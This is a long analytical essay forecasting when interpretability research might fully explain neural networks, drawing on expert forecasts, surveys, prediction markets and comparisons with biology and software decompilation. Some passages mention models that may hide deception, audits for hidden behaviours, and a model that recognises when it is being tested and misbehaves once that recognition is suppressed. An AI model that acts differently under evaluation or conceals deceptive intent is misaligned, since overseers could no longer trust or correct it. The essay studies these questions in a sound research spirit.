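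Forecasters can't extrapolate a trend from this record, because no two measurements of the share of a network that people understand have used the same method. The zero on the strictest tests doesn't reveal a trend either, since a method can improve a great deal before it scores above zero. In a table of durations, forecasters can list the time needed to explain a whole language model mechanistically only as "more than 11 years, censored". The modular-addition network shows that researchers can complete such an explanation for a very small network with one task.

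### Help from AI systems

Past rates would matter less if AI systems could take over the research. In 2026 several groups published agents that do parts of it. *MechRL* (2026) divides the search for a circuit into three steps. A researcher chooses a behaviour and a way to measure it, decides which components to treat as the network's parts, and then removes the connections that the behaviour does not need. The first two steps happen once for each behaviour, but the last can involve tens of thousands of connections. The paper's agent learns to do the last step by trial and error. Older programs such as ACDC had already automated that step. Neither the agent nor these programs interpret what the remaining components compute.

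Other agents attempt the interpretation. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes one that chooses which features to study, then proposes and refines explanations, whereas earlier systems needed a person to specify the feature. Khan and colleagues' agents explained most parts of small planted circuits, but the researchers say that explaining circuits in general still depends largely on people.

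It is also hard to tell whether an agent's explanation is good. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) compares an agent's explanations with those of human experts on six published circuits. The explanations seemed to agree, but a closer look revealed problems with using agreement as a test. Explanations are open-ended, an agent's conclusions can vary a lot between runs, and there is often no known correct answer. An agent may also have read about a published circuit during training, and could then repeat the experts' conclusions without analysing anything.

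None of these papers measures how much faster a whole research project becomes, and the total gain depends on the work that remains for people. If agents do a share *s* of the work *k* times faster, the project speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-s)+s/k}$$

If agents do half the work a hundred times faster, the project goes only about twice as fast. If they do 90% of it, the project goes about nine times as fast. The share of the work they do therefore matters more than their speed, and that share will stay limited as long as people have to judge the explanations. Gao's measures are the closest equivalent in interpretability to the exact check that let agents decompile *Snowboard Kids 2* unattended. An agent could use them to check its own work, but every attempt so far would score zero on the strictest one, so the agent could not tell a better explanation from a worse one.

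## What researchers and prediction markets expect

Interpretability has no measured trend to extrapolate, so forecasters have had to rely on judgement to predict when it will succeed. Their forecasts range from a complete decoding of neural networks by 2028 to no complete decoding in time to be useful. Much of that range exists because forecasters define success differently.

### Forecasts from people in the field

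The best-known forecast is in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published in April 2025. He would "bet strongly" that, on its current trajectory, the field will produce an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years, so between 2030 and 2035. This would be a check-up with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, such as tendencies to lie or seek power, in even very advanced models. It would not need to explain the whole network, just as a hospital scan can reveal a tumour without explaining how the whole body works. Of the four milestones, it is closest to behavioural prediction, since auditors would use the scan to predict where a model will misbehave.

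Amodei also said that Anthropic's goal is that by 2027 "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". He attached no probability to it, and it will be hard to score because nobody has a complete list of a model's problems. Researchers can only measure the share they find of the problems they planted or already knew about. In the AuditBench tests of hidden behaviours, tools for examining the model's internals helped an AI agent only a little, and only with the easiest models.

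He was optimistic because, he wrote, researchers could now trace a model's thoughts and identify millions of concepts inside it, and a year earlier they could do neither. But he also reported that Anthropic had found just over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. By those figures, researchers had found about 3% at most. To find a billion in five to ten years, they would have to double the number about five times, or once every one to two years. A useful scan might need far fewer, but the disappointing results with sparse autoencoders suggest that finding many features does not yet give researchers a working diagnostic tool.

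Neel Nanda was more pessimistic in a July 2025 interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin. In Wiblin's summary, the most ambitious version of the field is "probably dead", because Nanda sees no path to deep and reliable understanding before competition pushes companies to deploy human-level or superhuman AI. If that deployment came later, researchers would have more time. Nanda had moved from expecting a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal". He still hopes for tools that detect deception with medium reliability and work alongside other safeguards. Wiblin suggested that one reason no tool could offer more certainty is that a model's deception could be hidden in the 10%, or the 1%, that nobody understands.

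Amodei and Nanda disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Amodei thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027, three to nine years before he expected an interpretability "MRI". He recognized that interpretability might not be ready in time, and hoped that export controls on chips could give it another year or two. The two differ mainly on how reliable the tools can become. Nanda does not think we should expect any branch of safety research to deliver confidence that a model is not deceptive.

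Eric Ho of Goodfire gives the earliest date for complete success. According to Sequoia Capital's introduction to its interview with him, he predicts that "we'll fully decode neural nets by 2028". Leo Gao has the same goal but is much more cautious. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, he expects a lot of progress in the next few years but gives no date. One supporter replied that a research agenda should count as promising if it could lead somewhere "given 10 years of effort, plus maybe lots of AI labour".

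### A survey question about "true reasons"

The largest sample of opinion comes from a survey of AI researchers that Katja Grace has led four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. In the 2023 round, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), 912 respondents rated how likely it was that users of typical state-of-the-art systems in 2028 would be able to know the "true reasons" for a particular choice. This required the AI to explain its internal decision-making process correctly and in a way humans can understand. The median answer was "unlikely", defined as a 10 to 40% chance, and only 20% of respondents gave it better than even odds.

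With 912 answers, the sampling error on that 20% is about 2.6 percentage points either way. The wording is a bigger source of uncertainty. The median answer to a related question, whether at least some leading systems in 2043 could "be trusted to accurately explain their actions", was an even chance. The first question is about typical systems and the second about only some, so the difference between the answers may not reflect a rise in probability over fifteen years.

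Results from the December 2024 survey round, published in September 2026, show how much a question's wording can change the answer. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), respondents put a 50% chance on machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. Machines that could do every task could presumably do every job, yet the answers are 56 years apart.

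Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) treat effects like this as evidence that even the average answer to a question may be a poor guide. They add that their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting, although averages of many noisy guesses have been fairly accurate in other settings. The 2024 survey also probably under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, where some of the most important interpretability work happens, because those companies publish less and less at the venues where AI Impacts found the researchers it surveyed.

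The "true reasons" question also leaves open how users would know that an explanation was correct. Someone reran it as a poll on the forecasting site Manifold, *For typical SOTA AI systems in 2028*, where 28 people voted. One commenter objected to relying on an AI's account of itself without a way to verify it. Nanda gave Wiblin an example of why verification matters. Researchers asked a model whether magnesium or aluminium has the bigger atomic number, then asked again with the order reversed. The model sometimes contradicted itself, and supported each answer with reasoning that never mentioned the order. A respondent who expects models to become honest about themselves could give the same answer as one who expects researchers to read a model's reasons directly, but only the second is forecasting progress in interpretability.

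### Prediction markets

Manifold also hosts markets where people trade shares, mostly for play money, that pay out if an event happens. A price of 33% should mean that traders see about a one-in-three chance. The market closest to ambitious interpretability is Manifold's *What percentage of mechanistic interpretability is solved for GPT-2?*, which stood at 33% with eight traders in April 2026, down from 35% with seven traders in September 2025.

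The rules make that price almost impossible to interpret. The question in the title is what percentage is solved now, but the market resolves yes only when researchers broadly agree that GPT-2 is solved. One passage in the rules requires them to understand "the majority" of its internal computations, and another requires them to understand its operations fully. The market also stays open until they agree, so it can never resolve no. One trader pointed this out and suggested replacing the market.

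A market like this mixes up how likely an event is with how long people must wait for it. Suppose a trader is certain that GPT-2 will be solved eventually but wants a return of 5% a year on the money tied up. For a share that pays 100 after *T* years, the trader will pay

$$\frac{100}{1.05^{T}}$$

which comes to 33 when *T* is about 23 years. The same price would suit a trader who sees a one-in-three chance of success next week and no chance after that.

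Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, runs a much busier market on Manifold, *By the end of 2026, will we have transparency into any useful internal pattern*, which closes at the end of that year. Traders are betting on whether anyone will find, inside a large language model, a pattern whose meaning was unfamiliar to AI and cognitive science in 2006. The market began with a paper in which researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Yudkowsky was unimpressed, because AI programs from decades earlier could also store a tower's location. When a trader asked for an example of a behaviour whose explanation might qualify, he suggested "being able to talk like a person".

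One new pattern would be enough for a yes, even if the rest of the network remained unexplained. If researchers explained a whole network but every part was already familiar, the answer would still be no. One trader wondered whether everything might be made of "like a dozen things all of which are known". The trigonometry in the modular-addition network would presumably not count, because it was already known. Anthropic's workspace findings might not count either, since they are named after a theory that cognitive scientists already had in 2006.

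The price fell from 20% in late November 2025, with 799 traders, to 11% in mid-December, with 802. If a discovery were equally likely every day, three weeks would have lowered the price only to about 19%, so traders must have changed their minds or someone must have placed large bets. Yudkowsky will decide the result by his personal judgement. He sold his shares to avoid any appearance of a conflict of interest, but traders still have to predict his opinion as well as the research.

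Readers of Gao's posts have argued about another market, on whether researchers will solve ambitious interpretability by 2028. Its creator would accept a solution that relied heavily on AI assistants, which one participant thought was the only likely route. But if AI transformed the world before interpretability was solved, the creator would probably cancel the market. The price therefore leaves out some of the futures in which AI advances fastest, and a forecaster needs to include them.

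Some markets have narrower criteria. Manifold's *By 2028 will we be able to identify distinct submodules/algorithms within LLMs?* resolves yes only if researchers find ten working parts in a large model, or find one and prove there are no others, and show that the model uses them. For instance, if one part sorts lists, reversing it should make the model sort backwards. One commenter doubted that such parts have clear boundaries, because a task may use most of the network a little. The creator replied that the market would most likely resolve no in that case. Another market was on whether researchers would extract a novel program from a language model's weights into an ordinary programming language by 2026, which is close to decompiling the model. It closed at 23% with 13 traders, according to Accrue, a site that lists markets.

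Traders are more hopeful about revenue. In Manifold's *What is the largest annual revenue a single company will get via mechanistic interpretability*, 16 traders together gave a 64% chance that some company would get at least $10 million in revenue from interpretability in 2028. This fits Nanda's "medium big deal" and could happen even if nobody ever explains a whole network.

### The one market with a result

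In December 2022 Nanda published a list of 200 concrete open problems in mechanistic interpretability. Manifold's *By 2025, percent of 200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability solved?* (2023) resolved at 14% because its creator counted 29 "solved" problems at the start of 2025, up from 12 when the market opened in July 2023.

At that pace, about one a month, the other 171 problems would take nearly 15 more years. But the market counted a problem as solved if Nanda's list showed any existing work on it, even if that work didn't solve it. The count could also be too low, since researchers may have worked on a problem without anyone updating the list. The market's creator found a problem marked as solved in one copy of the list but not in the other. The projection for yeast genes had a similar weakness, but it drew on decades of data.

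### How far to trust the numbers

| Forecast | Deadline | Stated chance | Nearest milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's MRI | 2030 to 2035 | Would "bet strongly" | Behavioural prediction, for faults |
| Anthropic's goal | 2027 | None given | Behavioural prediction, for faults |
| Ho | 2028 | None given | Mechanistic explanation of whole networks |
| Nanda | Before companies deploy human-level AI | "Probably dead" | Mechanistic explanation of whole networks |
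| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | 2028 | 10 to 40% | Mechanistic explanation of single decisions |
| GPT-2 market | None that can produce a no | 33% | Mechanistic explanation of one whole network |
| Yudkowsky's market | End of 2026 | 11% in December 2025 | None |

Only Ho, Nanda and the GPT-2 market address explaining a whole network, and none of them gives both a usable probability and a date. The most precise numbers in the table are about other questions.

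The best-known forecasters also have a stake in the subject. Amodei wrote his essay partly to persuade other companies and governments to support interpretability, and said that Anthropic would try to gain a commercial advantage from it. Ho's company depends on interpretability. Nanda's pessimism about his own field seems less self-interested, but it supports his team's decision, announced later, to give up on complete reverse-engineering. These interests don't make the forecasts wrong, but they are a reason to give more weight to the forecasters' arguments than to their confidence, as Dalrymple's 99.8% forecast for the worm also suggests.

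Manifold claims that its forecasts are on average within four percentage points of the true probability. That average covers the whole site, including elections and other questions with clear and early answers. It is weak evidence of the accuracy of a market with eight traders and defective rules, and one resolved market on interpretability is not nearly enough to check the accuracy of the others.

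Resolving a market early is risky because researchers may reinterpret a result after it is published. Nanda told Wiblin that the Eiffel Tower edit may have drowned out the original fact without removing it. If someone mentioned the tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the edited model could answer "Rome". A market on whether researchers could rewrite a model's knowledge might have paid out before anyone noticed the problem.

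None of these forecasters derives a number from past cases. Amodei extrapolates from the field's recent results and calls people's ignorance of how their own AI systems work "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology", which would discourage looking for precedents. Nanda compares interpretability to biology, which achieves a great deal without complete understanding, but does not use biology's history to estimate a duration. Grace and colleagues recommend reference classes as one of several noisy methods worth combining, but their survey collected probabilities, not the cases behind them. Kaufman's estimate of 350 years for simulating a human brain was crude, but he showed how he got there from the worm. Readers could therefore replace any figure they disagreed with, which they can't do with Amodei's five to ten years or the market's 33%.

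## Which past cases neural networks resemble

To base a forecast on past cases, a forecaster has to decide which ones are similar enough to a neural network. Researchers have disagreed about this for years, mostly over whether a network is more like an organism or a machine. Their reasons matter more than these labels, since each side points to some feature that supposedly makes a system slow or quick to understand. Forecasters can check these claims against the histories of the worm, the genome, protein structure and software.

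### Computational irreducibility

In *The limited upside of interpretability*, Peter S. Park (2022) writes that biological systems are plausibly the best reference class for large networks. He quotes Olah's remark that machine learning has "the elegance of biology, not the elegance of math or physics". Evolution and training are both simple processes that produce complicated structures nobody planned.

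Park's main argument is that such systems are computationally irreducible, a term from the physicist Stephen Wolfram. A system is irreducible if nobody can find out its future state faster than by letting it run. The Earth's orbit is reducible, because astronomers can calculate the planet's position millions of years ahead without working through every moment in between. Ecologists have no similar shortcut for predicting what an invasive species will do to a forest. Wolfram's *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* also connects machine learning and biological evolution with irreducibility.

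Park expects an advanced AI acting in the world to be irreducible for the same reasons as an ecosystem. Nobody can list in advance which features of the AI's surroundings will matter, its parts interact in complicated ways, and it can create situations that have never existed before. The most efficient way to predict its behaviour would then be to run it in those exact surroundings. Park thinks a detailed causal understanding would take an unrealistic amount of time and computing power. Researchers could still predict some coarse facts, but he expects these to be limited in scope.

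A toy system helps show what irreducibility rules out. It is a row of cells, each containing 0 or 1, that all update at once, over and over. A cell becomes 1 if it and both its neighbours are 1, or if it is 0 and exactly one neighbour is 1. Otherwise it becomes 0. From a random start, the rows keep looking random, and the natural way to find the thousandth row is to work out every row before it.

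Some questions have quick answers, though. Three 1s side by side can appear only where the row before had five, which in turn needed seven in the row before that. After *t* steps, three neighbouring cells are all 1 only if

$$3+2t$$

neighbouring cells were all 1 at the start. For a thousand steps, that is 2,003 cells, and anyone can look for them without running the system at all.

In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for such coarse descriptions systematically. They studied rows of cells like this one, known as cellular automata, and built simpler automata that reproduce the originals' large-scale behaviour but not their fine detail. They found that an irreducible system can be predictable at this coarser level, though they did not study neural networks. A coarse description can also leave out nearly everything.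 The rule about three 1s, for example, gives no information about the rest of the row.

Readers who replied to Park argued that a few coarse facts might be all that safety researchers need. Someone who knows roughly how a strong chess program works can predict that it will win, even though nobody can predict its moves without running it. In 2022, one commenter imagined researchers finding the computation an AI uses to check whether it is in a test, changing the result, and watching the AI start to misbehave. The commenter called this picture unrealistically optimistic, but Anthropic's researchers have since come close to it by suppressing Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests. Researchers can therefore at least sometimes extract coarse but important facts with little effort.

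Park answers that a trait can be simple in behaviour but complicated inside. Biologists learned almost entirely from behaviour that animals evolved a drive for sex instead of a wish to leave as many descendants as possible. They still understand very little about which genes combine to produce that drive. Park expects deceptive intent to be at least as hard to find in a network's internals. The Sonnet result doesn't refute this, because it concerned a single trait that showed up in existing tests, and Park is most worried about situations that nobody has tested.

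His argument has a larger gap when used for forecasting, because irreducibility limits prediction, not explanation. Three short sentences fully describe how the row of cells works, even though there may be no known shortcut for predicting the thousandth row. The ecologists Park takes the idea from also write that people can often explain an ecosystem's behaviour in hindsight. Irreducibility could therefore make a finished explanation of a network less useful, but it isn't by itself a reason to expect that explanation to take longer.

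### The Human Brain Project

Park's example is the Human Brain Project. In 2009 its founder, the neuroscientist Henry Markram, told a TED audience that he could simulate the brain's 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses within ten years. Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* (2023) reports that the project started in 2013 with a promise of €1 billion and received €607 million. The project ended in 2023 without having simulated a whole brain. Park blames this failure on irreducibility and warns that Anthropic could waste its money the same way.

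People who followed the project closely give other reasons. Scientific American's *Why the Human Brain Project Went Wrong* (2015) reports that Markram and two other scientists controlled the board, and therefore how funds were distributed, and that some board members' own projects benefited. A mediation committee of 27 scientists sided with the critics on almost every point and faulted the project for raising "unrealistic expectations". In 2014 the leaders had cut much of the research on cognition, and 18 laboratories left. The later article also reports repeated changes of direction and results so fragmented that one member, Yves Frégnac, said he saw only "bits of the brain". Neither article mentions irreducibility. EBRAINS's *Independent expert report* is much more favourable and credits the project with brain atlases and simulation platforms. EBRAINS is the project's successor and has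 an interest in the project's reputation, but even its report doesn't list a simulated human brain among the achievements.

The project is weak evidence about how hard brains are to understand. Bad management could explain much of its failure, and it did not spend ten years trying to simulate a brain, because within about two years it was shifting towards general tools for neuroscience. Its original goal also has little bearing on neural networks. A successful simulation would have given researchers a brain they could run, and developers can already run any network they have trained.

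The critics' scientific objection is more relevant. They said that reproducing the brain in such detail would not explain memory or emotion, just as copying a computer atom by atom would reveal little about its software. Interpretability researchers already have a perfect copy of the network, but they still have to explain how it works.

### How long an explanation has to be

Hendrycks and Hiscott also compare networks to living things, but for different reasons. In their AI Frontiers article, they describe both as complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts interact through many weak connections. Scientists rarely explain such systems by starting with the smallest parts. Meteorologists don't follow individual molecules, and few psychologists try to measure what each neuron contributes to a thought.

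The difference may come from the weak connections between a program's parts. A function in a game usually calls a few others, whereas a neuron in an ordinary network typically takes input from every neuron in the previous layer. Gao and colleagues found much smaller circuits in their sparse models, so dense connections seem to make a network harder to explain. The number of parts can't explain the difference, since large programs also have a great many.

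Hendrycks and Hiscott also doubt that anyone could reduce the behaviour of a leading model, whose weights take up terabytes, to an explanation of less than a kilobyte (about a paragraph). If that were possible, they argue, developers could probably have built a far smaller model in the first place. A summary would also leave out unusual cases, where many of the risks lie. They quote Geoffrey Hinton's 2018 remark that if there were simple rules for deciding whether an image contains a pedestrian, someone would have solved the problem long ago.

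This is convincing against a one-paragraph explanation, but nobody expects one for an operating system either. Someone who reads 250 words a minute, eight hours a day, gets through about 30 million words in a working year, or 180 megabytes at six bytes a word. An explanation that one person could read in a year would therefore have to be about 5,600 times smaller than a terabyte of weights, rather than a billion times smaller. Nanda and colleagues' formula for modular addition is an even greater compression, but it is not exact, and their network did only that one task.

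A long account can also be easy to understand. A telephone directory, for example, is almost impossible to shorten, but it is easy to follow. If much of a language model's size comes from separate facts, a complete account of it could be enormous but conceptually simple, and AI systems could do most of the cataloguing. If the size comes from many rules that interfere with one another, the account would be hard to follow as well as long. Nobody knows how much of the size comes from each. Size is therefore a good reason to doubt that any one person will ever understand a whole large model, but a weaker reason to doubt that a research field could.

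### What researchers can do to a network but not to a brain

Olah, whom Park quotes in favour of the comparison with biology, also wrote the best-known list of ways it fails. In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), he says he is struck by how much easier his job is than a neuroscientist's, and gives six reasons:

- Researchers can record every neuron's response to millions of inputs, without noise, and repeat the recording whenever they like.
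- They have the strength of every connection as well as the wiring.
- Many networks reuse the same weights, which leaves fewer distinct neurons to study. Olah puts the early visual layers of one image network at about 1,000 neurons, compared with 150 million in the first visual area of the human brain.
- They can use feature visualisation, which helps to separate what a neuron detects from what merely accompanies it.
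- They can switch off neurons or edit single connections. In one network that generates images, researchers removed trees and windows from the pictures this way.
- Everyone can study the same specimen. Olah and his collaborators all know, for example, that neuron 447 in a certain layer of that image network detects cars.

The first two would have saved the worm's researchers decades. The Princeton atlas took seven years. With an artificial network of 302 neurons, a researcher could disturb each neuron in turn and record all the others in 302 runs, which would take an ordinary computer about a second.

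Some of the other advantages have shrunk since 2021. Language models apply the same weights at every word, but a large one still has millions of distinct neurons. Feature visualisation has proved less reliable than it first seemed. A shared network is useful only while people keep studying it, which is why many researchers still work on GPT-2, but outsiders can't inspect the internals of the leading commercial models.

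Potts makes a more general version of the argument. Neural networks are "closed, deterministic systems that we designed and built ourselves", so they should be much easier to understand than living things. Determinism makes experiments repeatable, but a deterministic system can still be hard to work out. The MD5 function hidden in Jane Street's puzzle, for example, is deterministic and deliberately hard to reverse. A language model is also less closed once it can browse the web and run programs, and people didn't design the mechanisms that need explaining. Potts adds that biologists are undaunted by their own task, but they haven't finished it, so their confidence doesn't help a forecaster.

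A commenter who had worked in neuroscience doubted that easier access is enough. Many interpretability researchers, the commenter wrote, seem to assume that neuroscientists could figure everything out if they could record any neuron, change anything and run many more experiments. The commenter agreed that easier access is an important difference, but thought interpretability has the same fundamental problems as neuroscience and has more to learn from that field's failures than from its successes. The microprocessor study is the best evidence for this, since full access to the chip did not lead to an explanation of it. Park takes a similar view and expects easier access to speed up the work only moderately.

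### Pope's case for optimism

Quintin Pope accepts the comparison with brains but draws the opposite conclusion. In *The Case for Radical Optimism about Interpretability* (2021), he asks the reader to imagine that an alien has given us some AI agents. Each agent is different, and nobody can pause or copy them. Investigators have only 1960s technology, and their only way to look inside an agent is to insert up to ten electrodes, all much larger than its circuits. Most people would expect the investigators to learn almost nothing.

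These were roughly the conditions under which scientists studied brains. Yet in 1953 James Olds and Peter Milner found places in rats' brains where an electric current acted as a reward and changed the rats' behaviour. Ten years later, Robert Heath reported similar results in people. Brains did not evolve to be easy to study. Pope therefore concludes that capable systems can be fairly readable by accident, and that developers who aimed for readability should do better.

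One reader objected that brains have to survive injuries, so they contain many backups, which may be why a crude electrode works at all. A trained network might be more like the shortest possible program for a task, which would be very hard to read. Pope replied that developers often add random noise during training, which should also favour sturdy and redundant designs.

Pope suggested that brains are readable partly because their connections are sparse, and proposed encouraging sparsity when training neural networks. Gao and colleagues' sparse models later provided evidence for this idea. But Pope also expected developers to make models much easier to interpret with little loss of performance, which the sparse models did not achieve.

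Nanda's examples from neuroscience are mostly about influencing behaviour, not explaining it. Olds and Milner found where to apply the current, but not how the brain works out what is rewarding, and neuroscientists still can't fully explain this. The history of brain stimulation therefore supports his hope for partial tools much better than it supports a forecast of when neural networks will be completely reverse-engineered.

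### The four cases side by side

The table compares neural networks with the four past cases on the features that came up in these arguments and in the case histories.

| Feature | Worm's nervous system | Human genome | Protein structure | Compiled games | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete readout | No: wiring, but not connection strengths | Yes | Yes, for the sequence | Yes | Yes |
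| Cheap experiments | No | No, though easier in microbes | No: weeks to months per structure | Yes | Yes |
| Human author | No | No | No | Yes | Only of the architecture and training |
| Agreed score | No | No | Yes | Yes: share of code matched | No |
| Exact check | No | No | Nearly: limited by measurement error | Yes | No |
| Stable target | Yes, but worms vary | Yes for the sequence, though the goal changed | Yes | Yes | Yes for one model, no for "the latest model" |
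| Size | 302 neurons, several thousand synapses | About 3 billion letters | Often a few hundred amino acids | 8 to 32 megabytes for the Mario and Zelda games | From 226,000 weights for modular addition to terabytes |

No case in the table matches neural networks on every feature. If we leave out size and take a single fixed model as the target, the genome matches networks on five of the six remaining features, the worm on four, and proteins and games on three each.

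Choosing the genome for that reason would be a mistake, because the count depends on which rows are in the table. Adding rows for "runs on a processor" and "has identical copies" would bring games level with the genome, but we would have learned nothing new about how long reverse-engineering takes. A feature should count only if there is some reason to think it changed the speed of the work.

### Features that affected the speed

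Size seems to explain very little of the difference in how long the cases took. The worm is by far the smallest system apart from a single protein, and it has been one of the slowest to reverse-engineer. *Ocarina of Time* took slightly less time than *Super Mario 64*, though its cartridge was four times as large. Size probably matters between two systems of the same kind, because the larger one has more to work through, so a large language model should take longer than a small one.

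The most obvious similarities are superficial. Artificial neurons are named after brain cells, and a file of weights is a long string of symbols like a genome, but neither fact would affect how fast the research goes. Neural networks run on computers, which matters only because it makes experiments cheap and repeatable.

Better access helps with prediction, as the model trained on recordings from living worms showed, but it has done less for explanation. Biologists have the whole yeast genome and can delete its genes one by one, yet they still can't explain what hundreds of its proteins do. This is partly because biologists have neglected those proteins, so the yeast case doesn't prove that access is unimportant.

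An agreed score also helps mainly with prediction. Protein researchers had such a score, but they benefited from it only once they had enough data and a suitable learning method, and it did not lead them to an explanation of how proteins fold.

An exact check has a more direct effect, because it let strangers and unattended AI agents share the work on the games. Neural networks have no such check, which is a good reason to expect them to take longer to reverse-engineer than games.

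A stable target also seems to matter, since Samba's developers spent 21 years catching up with Microsoft. Researchers have some control over this with neural networks because they can pick one model and stay with it.

The remaining difference is that compiled software, unlike the biological cases, had a human author, so the volunteers had readable code to recover and familiar habits to guess from. But compiled software is also the only case with an exact check, so we can't tell from how quickly it was reverse-engineered whether the author or the check mattered more. If the check mattered more, better tests could make network research much faster. If the author did, better tests would help only where there is something readable to find.

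### The disagreement that decides the choice

The choice of reference class depends on why biologists have taken so long to explain organisms. They may have been unable to measure or change enough of the system. Researchers don't have that problem with neural networks, so the biological record would be far too pessimistic, and software would be the closest case even though explanations of software can be checked exactly. Or biologists may have been slow because evolved systems aren't organised in parts that people can easily recognise and describe. Training might produce networks that are hard to explain for the same reason. The genome would then be the better reference class, since researchers have had its complete sequence for more than 20 years and are still working out what it does.

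Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a trained network contains implicit explanations that people can extract and understand. Their argument relies on the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which they present as a conjecture. The Clock algorithm for modular addition is an example in its favour, but it comes from a tiny network trained on a task with a simple rule. It may not be typical of the algorithms in a model trained on most of the internet.

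For mechanistic explanation, the evidence so far favours the second possibility. Interpretability researchers have had full access to networks from the beginning, and after more than a decade they can't explain a whole language model. If access had been the main obstacle, they should be further along. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the field was small for much of that time and its methods are still improving.

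The answer could also change, because developers choose how to train a network, whereas biologists have to study the worm as it is. If someone found a way to train capable models with few connections and clearly separated parts, those models would resemble software more than today's do. Gao and colleagues' sparse models are a step in that direction, but the method isn't yet practical for the largest models.

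## Combining the cases into a forecast

A forecaster who can't tell whether neural networks are more like software or more like a genome has to decide how much weight to give each past case. Philosophers and statisticians have proposed rules for this, but all of them require some judgement. Depending on the weights, a forecaster could use the same four case histories to put the chance of explaining a whole network within ten years at 4%, 8% or 25%.

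### Rules for choosing a class

Hans Reichenbach, the philosopher who named the reference class problem, advised using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics. For Venn's consumptive Englishman, that would be consumptive Englishmen aged fifty, if there were enough data on them. If there were reliable statistics only for consumptives and for Englishmen aged fifty, the rule would not determine which class to use, because neither contains the other. Forecasters have the same difficulty with neural networks. The narrowest class, attempts to reverse-engineer networks, has one unfinished case and so no statistics. The next candidates, such as "systems with a complete readout" and "systems without a human author", overlap, but neither contains the other.

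*The reference class problem is your problem too* (Hájek, 2007) argues that changing the definition of probability doesn't help. The problem is most obvious when probability is defined as a frequency, but Hájek also finds it in other accounts, including those that define probability as a physical tendency or a degree of belief. Some versions avoid the problem, but only by giving no guidance about which probabilities to assign. A forecaster can call 8% a personal degree of belief, for example, but others can still ask which past cases make 8% more reasonable than 30%.

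*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* (2025) argues that statistical methods can reduce the problem for someone who predicts many individual outcomes at once, but can't solve it for a single case. A hospital can check its predictions against thousands of patients, but someone forecasting the first complete explanation of a language model has only one event to predict.

The usual compromise is to average over several classes. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, did this for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software that can do virtually any mental task as well as a person and as cheaply. He used four classes, including notable mathematical conjectures and ambitious technologies that an established field is trying to build, and worked out the yearly chance of success that each suggested. The class he thought most relevant supported chances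 from 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 50, and he chose 1 in 300 as his central estimate overall.

After also averaging over different ways of measuring research effort, Davidson put the chance of AGI by 2036 at 8%. Other choices he found plausible gave results from 1% to 18%. He says he set the weights by intuition. Weighting the classes by the quality of their data would have given more weight to the mathematical conjectures, which had the best data but which he considered the least informative class.

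Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo "Outside View"*, complains that people now use "outside view" for almost any argument that avoids details, including gut feelings and a distrust of claims that sound strange. He thinks people then trust these arguments more because real reference classes have a good reputation. Drawing on a comment from Eliezer Yudkowsky, he adds that a reference class needs a large sample and close similarity between the cases, and that a looser comparison is only an analogy. He also criticises averaging several methods with intuitive weights, and says the forecasting tournaments cited in its favour don't support it.

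One reviewer of the post argued that the distinction between inside and outside views is still useful, and that people misuse many good terms. The reviewer may be right about the vocabulary, but Kokotajlo's standard for a reference class is sensible. By that standard, the worm, the genome, protein structure and software are four analogies. Forecasters can still calculate with them, as long as they don't treat the result as a measured frequency.

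### One rate for all four cases

The illustrative example below estimates how often researchers reached a milestone per year of trying, counting from each case's complete readout.

| Case | Start of count | Mechanistic explanation | Behavioural prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Start of work on *Super Mario 64* | Reached after 2 years | Reached, counted as 2 years |
| Worm | Wiring diagram, 1986 | 40 years, censored | 40 years, censored |
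| Genome | Human sequence, 2003 | 23 years, censored | 23 years, censored |
| Protein structure | 1972 | 54 years, censored | Reached after 48 years |
| Total | | 1 success in 119 years | 2 successes in 113 years |

Biologists obtain protein sequences one at a time, so no single year marks their complete readout. The protein count therefore starts in 1972, when Anfinsen received a Nobel Prize for his work on how a protein's sequence determines its shape. Starting with the first published prediction in 1969 would add only three years. Software's time to behavioural prediction is actually close to zero, but entering zero would raise the final answer by less than half a percentage point.

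The quantity to estimate is the hazard rate, the chance per year that researchers reach the milestone, given that they haven't reached it before. Suppose this rate is the same number λ in every case and every year. The chance that a case is still unfinished after *t* years is then e<sup>−λt</sup>. For *d* successes in a total of *T* years, the likelihood of the whole record is proportional to

$$L(\lambda)=\lambda^{d}\,e^{-\lambda T}$$

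which is highest when λ = *d*/*T*. The unfinished cases affect the estimate only through the years they add to *T*. For mechanistic explanation the rate is 1/119 a year, and the chance of success within ten years is

$$1-e^{-10/119}\approx 8\%$$

For behavioural prediction the same calculation with 2/113 gives about 16%.

The figure for explanation depends entirely on software. Without software, there are no successes in 117 years, so the estimated rate is zero, which absurdly implies that researchers will never explain anything. Forecasters avoid this by adding an imaginary success, or part of one, to the record. Adding half a success gives a rate of 0.5/117 a year and a ten-year chance of about 4%, while adding a whole one gives a chance of about 8%.

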